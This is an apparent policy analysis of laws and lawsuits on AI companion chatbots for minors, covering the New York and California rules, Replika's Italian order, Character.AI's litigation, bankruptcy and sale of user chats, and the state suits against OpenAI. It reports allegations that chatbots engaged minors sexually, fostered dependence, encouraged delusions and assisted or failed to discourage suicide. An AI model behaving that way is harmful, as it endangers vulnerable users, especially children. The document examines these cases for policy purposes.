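The sixth item on the list bans only some uses of memory. A chatbot could still remember that a teenager wants answers in Spanish, but it could not bring up their parents' divorce if the teenager had mentioned it the day before. The law doesn't define "matters personal to the user", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a favourite football team.

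New York's memory rule, the sixth item, also lacks an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, which California's SB 1119 includes. On a plain reading, a chatbot could not use a conversation about suicide on Monday to respond more carefully on Tuesday. The attorney general can write regulations and may be able to fix this flaw.

The first item may change products most. The rule appears to end most character role-play for minors in New York, because a character such as a wizard in a fantasy game is a fictional character who is alive. Role-play is a common use of chatbots among American teenagers, especially boys.

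The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including ChatGPT and Claude. Exceptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only if the chatbot can't discuss anything else. That breadth is sensible because people also turn to general chatbots for company, but it makes vague terms a bigger problem. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. "I prefer your second essay" sounds like a personal opinion, while "your second essay is clearer" might be allowed.

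### Congress and other countries

The United States has no federal law on AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Congress has also been considering the broader Kids Online Safety Act. In February 2026, 40 attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's version and leave state laws in place (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta*, 2026). By July, twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws. A weak federal law that overrode them could leave children less protected than they are now.

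China has gone further in regulating attachment itself. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025 and finalised them in 2026. The draft told companies not to make dependence a design goal, to remind users after two hours of continuous use, and to let them leave easily. It also required a human to take over when a user threatened suicide and a guardian to consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. These rules cover adults as well as children, which the American laws mostly avoid doing.

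Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that causes significant harm through manipulation. The ban could apply to a companion that pleads with users to stay, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm. The Act also generally requires disclosure that a chatbot is AI, starting in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding vote.

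Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI pornography and chatbots that let users share content or search the web, but leaves a gap for private conversations with a companion chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap. A month earlier, the regulator, Ofcom, had begun investigating whether a companion site was checking ages before showing pornography. Australia already requires companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content to check users' ages, under industry codes in force since March 2026, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

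### Replika and the Italian order

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but had no real age check, and it could give children sexually inappropriate replies. Luka relied on its contract with users as its legal basis for using their data. Children in Italy can't make such a contract, so Luka had no legal basis for using theirs.

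Within days, Replika's companions were refusing erotic role-play everywhere, including with adults who had paid for it. The Italian order had not required this. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, presented the change as a safety decision, and it is uncertain how much the order prompted it.

Many users protested that their partners had become cold overnight, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored access to the January version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

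In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not properly identified a legal basis for its data use, and that the age checks it had since added still had defects. Luka reportedly had about 250,000 paying subscribers in early 2023, and an annual subscription cost about $70, so the fine was roughly a third of a year's subscription income. That is a significant amount, but the fine came more than two years after the order.

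The order was meant to protect children and their data, but its most visible result was that adults lost erotic role-play, which they could find in other apps. The age checks were still defective in 2025. The revolt also showed that a rule that removes part of a companion can hurt the people most attached to it, a problem phone-sex regulators never faced because no caller grieved when a line closed. Regulators of companion apps therefore have reason to require notice and a gradual withdrawal.

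### Character.AI and its young users

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that February. He had been in a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. Other families also sued, including two in Texas that December.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, saying she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also allowed the claim that the app was a defective product to go ahead. The company asked to appeal at once, arguing that its users have a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). Character.AI and Google settled several of the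 families' suits in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question in Garcia's case.

In October 2025, between the ruling and the settlement, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It reduced their chat time over several weeks and ended their access on 25 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing these steps as "more conservative than our peers". SB 243, which Newsom had signed two weeks before the announcement, did not require any such restriction. The lawsuits and the publicity around them seem to have changed the product more than legislation did.

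The company has not shown how many children stayed by claiming to be adults. Its records still held about 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors a year later, but that figure counts only children who gave an age under 18, so it excludes those who evaded the rule.

The Kentucky Attorney General sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it used characters from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey* to attract children, and that it put engagement ahead of their well-being.

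### Did liability bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The accounts point mainly to operational problems.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from Adams's court declaration, as the news site 404 Media reported them. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue had never passed $5.3 million a month. At those costs, it would have lost about $4.2 million even in its best month for revenue, before any legal bills, rent or advertising. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so legal costs can explain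 at most about half of the loss, and probably much less.

With more than 20 million monthly users, Character.ai spent up to 35 cents per user per month on computing, while its monthly revenue per user peaked at about 27 cents. Ads and in-app purchases, added in 2025 and 2026, did not close the gap. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

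Liability may still have determined when Character.AI failed. MiniMax also lost money on its companion apps, but investors covered the losses. A company facing state lawsuits and claims over children's deaths would find it much harder to raise that money, and Character.AI said many employees left because they doubted it would survive. It presumably also lost some of its keenest users when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Most likely, weak revenue made Character.AI dependent on new investors, and the lawsuits helped keep them away.

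Character.AI's bankruptcy is a poor test of whether liability deters harm. Companion companies that earn little can't pay large judgments, so the threat of one deters them less than it would a richer company. Law360 put Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

### The sale of the chats

Character.AI's most valuable remaining assets included its users' conversations. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of states told the court that any sale would have to address safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states later set nine conditions, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract.

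On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, with an offer of $10 million in cash. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge refused. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

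Forty-two attorneys general objected on 24 November to the sale of more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, including chat histories, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agreement did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the data. The states also pointed to the privacy policy, in which the company told users it did not sell personal information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

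Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

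The company stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that under-18s' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. The states had asked for at least that much, so their objection seems to have worked for those children. Adults' chats will move with the app so that users can continue their conversations. The exclusion also misses children who registered as adults, unless someone checks the accounts for them. The court will consider whether to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

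Under New York's new law, a court can hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to unreasonably limit their liability. That would not apply to an ordinary investment made through a new company, but it gives the owners of a small companion app less reason to expect that closing one company and opening another will protect them.

### The states sue OpenAI

Lawsuits have more force against a company that can pay. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading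 protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

The suits matter for companionship because people who use AI for company use ChatGPT more than any other chatbot. They could also lead to sweeping restrictions on ordinary use. A company afraid of liability may end every sad conversation with a hotline number, which protects the company more than it helps the user. None of the states' claims has reached a verdict yet.

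In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to about a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Replika, Chai and Nomi, asking for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Recalls would suit software because companies can withdraw an update quickly, but recalling a companion could repeat what happened to Replika's users.

### App stores, card networks and model suppliers

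Apple and Google ban pornographic apps but have been less strict with apps that have other uses. After the scandal over Grok's images, three US senators asked the two companies in January 2026 to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed. That month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in the two stores that could digitally undress people in photographs. Apple and Google removed some of them after the group complained. Both companies take a share of sales in their stores, which gives them the same conflict of interest that France Télécom had with Minitel.

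Card companies have acted more firmly against AI-generated images than against companions. In spring 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, tightened its rules under pressure from payment firms and banned models made to depict real people, but it still lost its card processing in May. The site kept running with other payment methods, and many of the banned models remained available elsewhere. 404 Media later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger host.

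Mastercard's rules for adult sites are also a poor fit for AI companions, because they mainly protect the people shown in the content, and a text companion shows nobody. A card network could instead require companion apps to check customers' ages, but neither Visa nor Mastercard has publicly done so.

AI has one intermediary that earlier adult media lacked, the company that supplies the model. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of the tests on its talking bear, much faster than any regulator could have acted. But a supplier can cut off only a business that rents its model. Character.AI runs open-weight models on processors it rents, and nobody could withdraw those models.

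### Can users and companies get round the rules?

California's and New York's laws differ most in how hard they are to evade and how much they burden law-abiding adults, two of the tests applied to earlier controls.

California's phone signal takes adults almost no effort. They enter an age once, and apps receive only an age bracket. It is also easy to evade, because a 14-year-old who enters an adult's age when setting up an old phone will look like an adult to every companion app on it. New York accepts users' own word about their age only when they say they are minors. Adults must prove their age some other way, which is harder to evade but more of a nuisance.

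Parents will matter a great deal under either system. Few New York telephone customers blocked sex lines when they had to request the block. SB 1119 avoids that problem by keeping memory off and sessions short until a parent changes the settings. But these defaults apply only to children whose phones identify them as children.

Users can also avoid the controls through web services. California's and New York's laws apply to any company that serves users in the state, but neither state can easily collect a penalty from a small company abroad. As with pornography, users could choose sites that ignore the law. Regulators can reach a companion site that charges by card more easily than a free pornography site, so a rule for card networks would help most here.

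Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because a person who runs one at home has no operator. Both states' laws bind whoever provides the chatbot to users, so they don't cover a teenager who runs a downloaded model on a good graphics card, which can be done without anyone else knowing. The laws' reach is unclear when someone connects a free character program to a model through OpenRouter, since several companies each supply part of the companion.

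This route is open mainly to people with some technical skill, and most children will use whatever is already on their phone. The laws could therefore change ordinary use a lot while missing many of the heaviest users, who have the strongest reason to look elsewhere. Enforcement on the big assistants is the first thing to watch, because ChatGPT's teen protections have already done badly in outside tests and a new law won't make its filters more accurate.

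### Free speech

Character Technologies based its free-speech objection on users' right to read what they like, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the objection does not require a chatbot to have rights. The company's opponents reply that a companion is a product, and that the law can require a safer design just as it can require a safer car.

Which side is right probably depends on the rule. A time limit or a ban on push notifications applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. New York's bans on opinions, flattery and emotional questions depend on the words of each reply, and American courts usually apply their strictest test to such rules.

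*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* gives the states limited help because it concerned sexual material that they could already keep from minors, not friendly conversations about school. The closer precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, finding that the state had not shown that the games caused harm. States would argue that a companion differs from a game because it adapts to one child and can draw on that child's secrets, but there is still little evidence of harm. California's defaults seem more likely to survive a challenge than New York's list.

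Business groups also object to the breadth of New York's law. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools and in effect ban minors from using them. Supporters, including Common Sense Media and the state attorney general, who helped write it, point out that companies can keep minors as customers by removing the listed features. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the targets as features that simulate companionship. The supporters' answer is persuasive for a homework tutor, which has no need to profess love, but weaker for a creative-writing tool meant to produce characters with feelings.

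### Privacy

Age checks create a record that someone used an AI companion, and the company that makes it may already hold years of their intimate conversations. A leak linking the two would be worse than a leaked list of visitors to a pornography site. New York requires companies to delete age information immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These are good protections if companies follow them, but users can't see whether they do.

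The chats themselves are the larger privacy risk. From July 2027, SB 1119 will forbid companies to sell children's personal information, but not adults'. An adult who passes the age check at Character.AI's new owner will therefore have shown that the ban does not cover their account.

Alerting parents raises a different problem, because some children confide in a chatbot out of fear of a parent. California requires a company that sees a credible and imminent risk of suicide either to notify a linked parent or to connect the child directly to a crisis line, and it allows the notification only if that does not risk serious harm to the child. The company will have to judge that risk from the conversation, often within minutes, and can choose the crisis line when unsure.
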